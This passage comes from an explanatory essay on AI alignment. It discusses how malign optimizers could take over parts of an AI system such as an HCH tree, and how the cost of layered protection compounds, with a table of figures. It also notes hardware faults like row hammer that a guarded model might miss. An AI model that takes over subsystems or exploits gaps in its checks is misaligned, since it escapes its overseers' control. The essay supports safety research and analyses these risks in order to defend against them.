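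Many mathematical arguments are long chains in which every step is necessary, so the assumption excludes many of them unless someone can restate them in a stable form. The proof also assumes that the judge settles the final, smallest claims correctly. It concerns debates between two trained systems, and someone would still have to show that the people in a tree could use the same method to discover what a program is optimizing for.

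### The cost of protection at every level

The people who run a tree also have to supply the resources for the checks. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of what makes it hard to formalize good reasoning for agents that are part of the world they act on, notes that such agents consist of parts that can work against each other. Taylor expected even the most efficient agents to need an "immune system". In her post about it, she modelled an agent as a tree, with an overall goal at the top, subagents with their own goals below, and their subagents further down. Something can corrupt the goals at every level, so the immune system would have to work at many levels.

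She worried about how these costs add up. Suppose the world spends an extra 10 per cent to keep nations from taking it over, each nation does the same with its cities, each city with its citizens, and so on down to the parts of cells. Total spending then rises by far more than 10 per cent, because each level pays to protect everything beneath it as well as itself. The total would rise much more slowly if each level added only 10 per cent of the original, unprotected cost.

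| Levels | Cost if each level adds 10% to everything below it | Cost if each level adds 10% of the original cost |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.95 times | 1.7 times |
| 50 | 117 times | 6 times |
| 100 | about 13,800 times | 11 times |

If the overhead of protection compounds over 50 levels to a factor of 117, a job that takes a month without protection takes almost ten years. This would hardly matter in an idealized tree, because a tree 117 times as large needs only about two more levels if each person has ten helpers. But it matters a great deal for a real system that has to compete with systems with less protection.

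Filter could add much more than 10 per cent to the computation. If each of its three checks takes twice as much computation as the work it examines, and that work includes checked answers from the level below, each level multiplies the computation by seven. Seven levels multiply it by more than 800,000. Checking only the final transcript would avoid this compounding, but the people in the middle of the tree would then be using unchecked answers.

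The smallest-circuit argument in Christiano's *Open question* gives a reason to hope for something that needs less computation. A tree that could find the useful part of a malign optimizer and run only that part would do less computation than the optimizer does. But finding that part may take far more computation than running it alone saves.

Taylor also argued that protection need not put an agent at a disadvantage. She compared corrupted subagents to cancer in whales. Cancer can kill a whale, but it can't then gather food, and anything that did live as whales do would need its own defences against cancer. Similarly, a malign optimizer that takes over an AI system must protect itself against its own subagents or lose control to them. Unless these takeovers continue forever, some agent with effective defences ends up in control, and it too has to spend resources on them. This is encouraging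 for careful developers who fear that rivals will do without protection, but it gives them no reason to expect that the agent that ends up in control will share their goals.

She noted another weakness in agents that care only about an ideal mathematical world and not about the machine they run on. They would defend against attacks that are possible in the ideal world but miss those that exploit hardware faults. One such fault, row hammer, lets a program change protected data by repeatedly reading nearby memory. A model trained to imitate an HCH tree could have the same weakness, since the people in the tree would be on guard against bad messages but have no reason to think about the model's memory chips.

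A commenter on Taylor's post raised the possibility that there is no final agent with good defences. A sophisticated malign optimizer might tolerate takeovers by its own subagents if it lost about as much to them as it gained by taking over others. The values that prevailed would then be those of the most efficient optimizers, whatever the original designers wanted. The commenter thought this was the most likely way for the orthogonality thesis to be false.

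The same commenter assumed that the overhead of protection would grow with the logarithm of a task's complexity. The right-hand column of the table fits this if complexity means the number of people in the tree, since each new level multiplies that number by a fixed amount and adds a fixed amount to the relative overhead. The commenter thought the overhead was quite unlikely to be large enough to cause an unrecoverable problem today, but it would be a "dealbreaker" for any attempt to prove that a protected system stays within a constant factor of the most efficient one, however large the task. Christiano wanted a similar guarantee for universality, with its constant k.

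Another reader doubted that well-built minds develop sophisticated malign optimizers. The human visual system does a great deal of processing and never seems to attempt a takeover. Brains may need little protection of the kind Taylor describes, or they may already have it in an unrecognised form. Unlike a brain, though, a tree that searches through all programs can find optimizers that never had to develop inside it.
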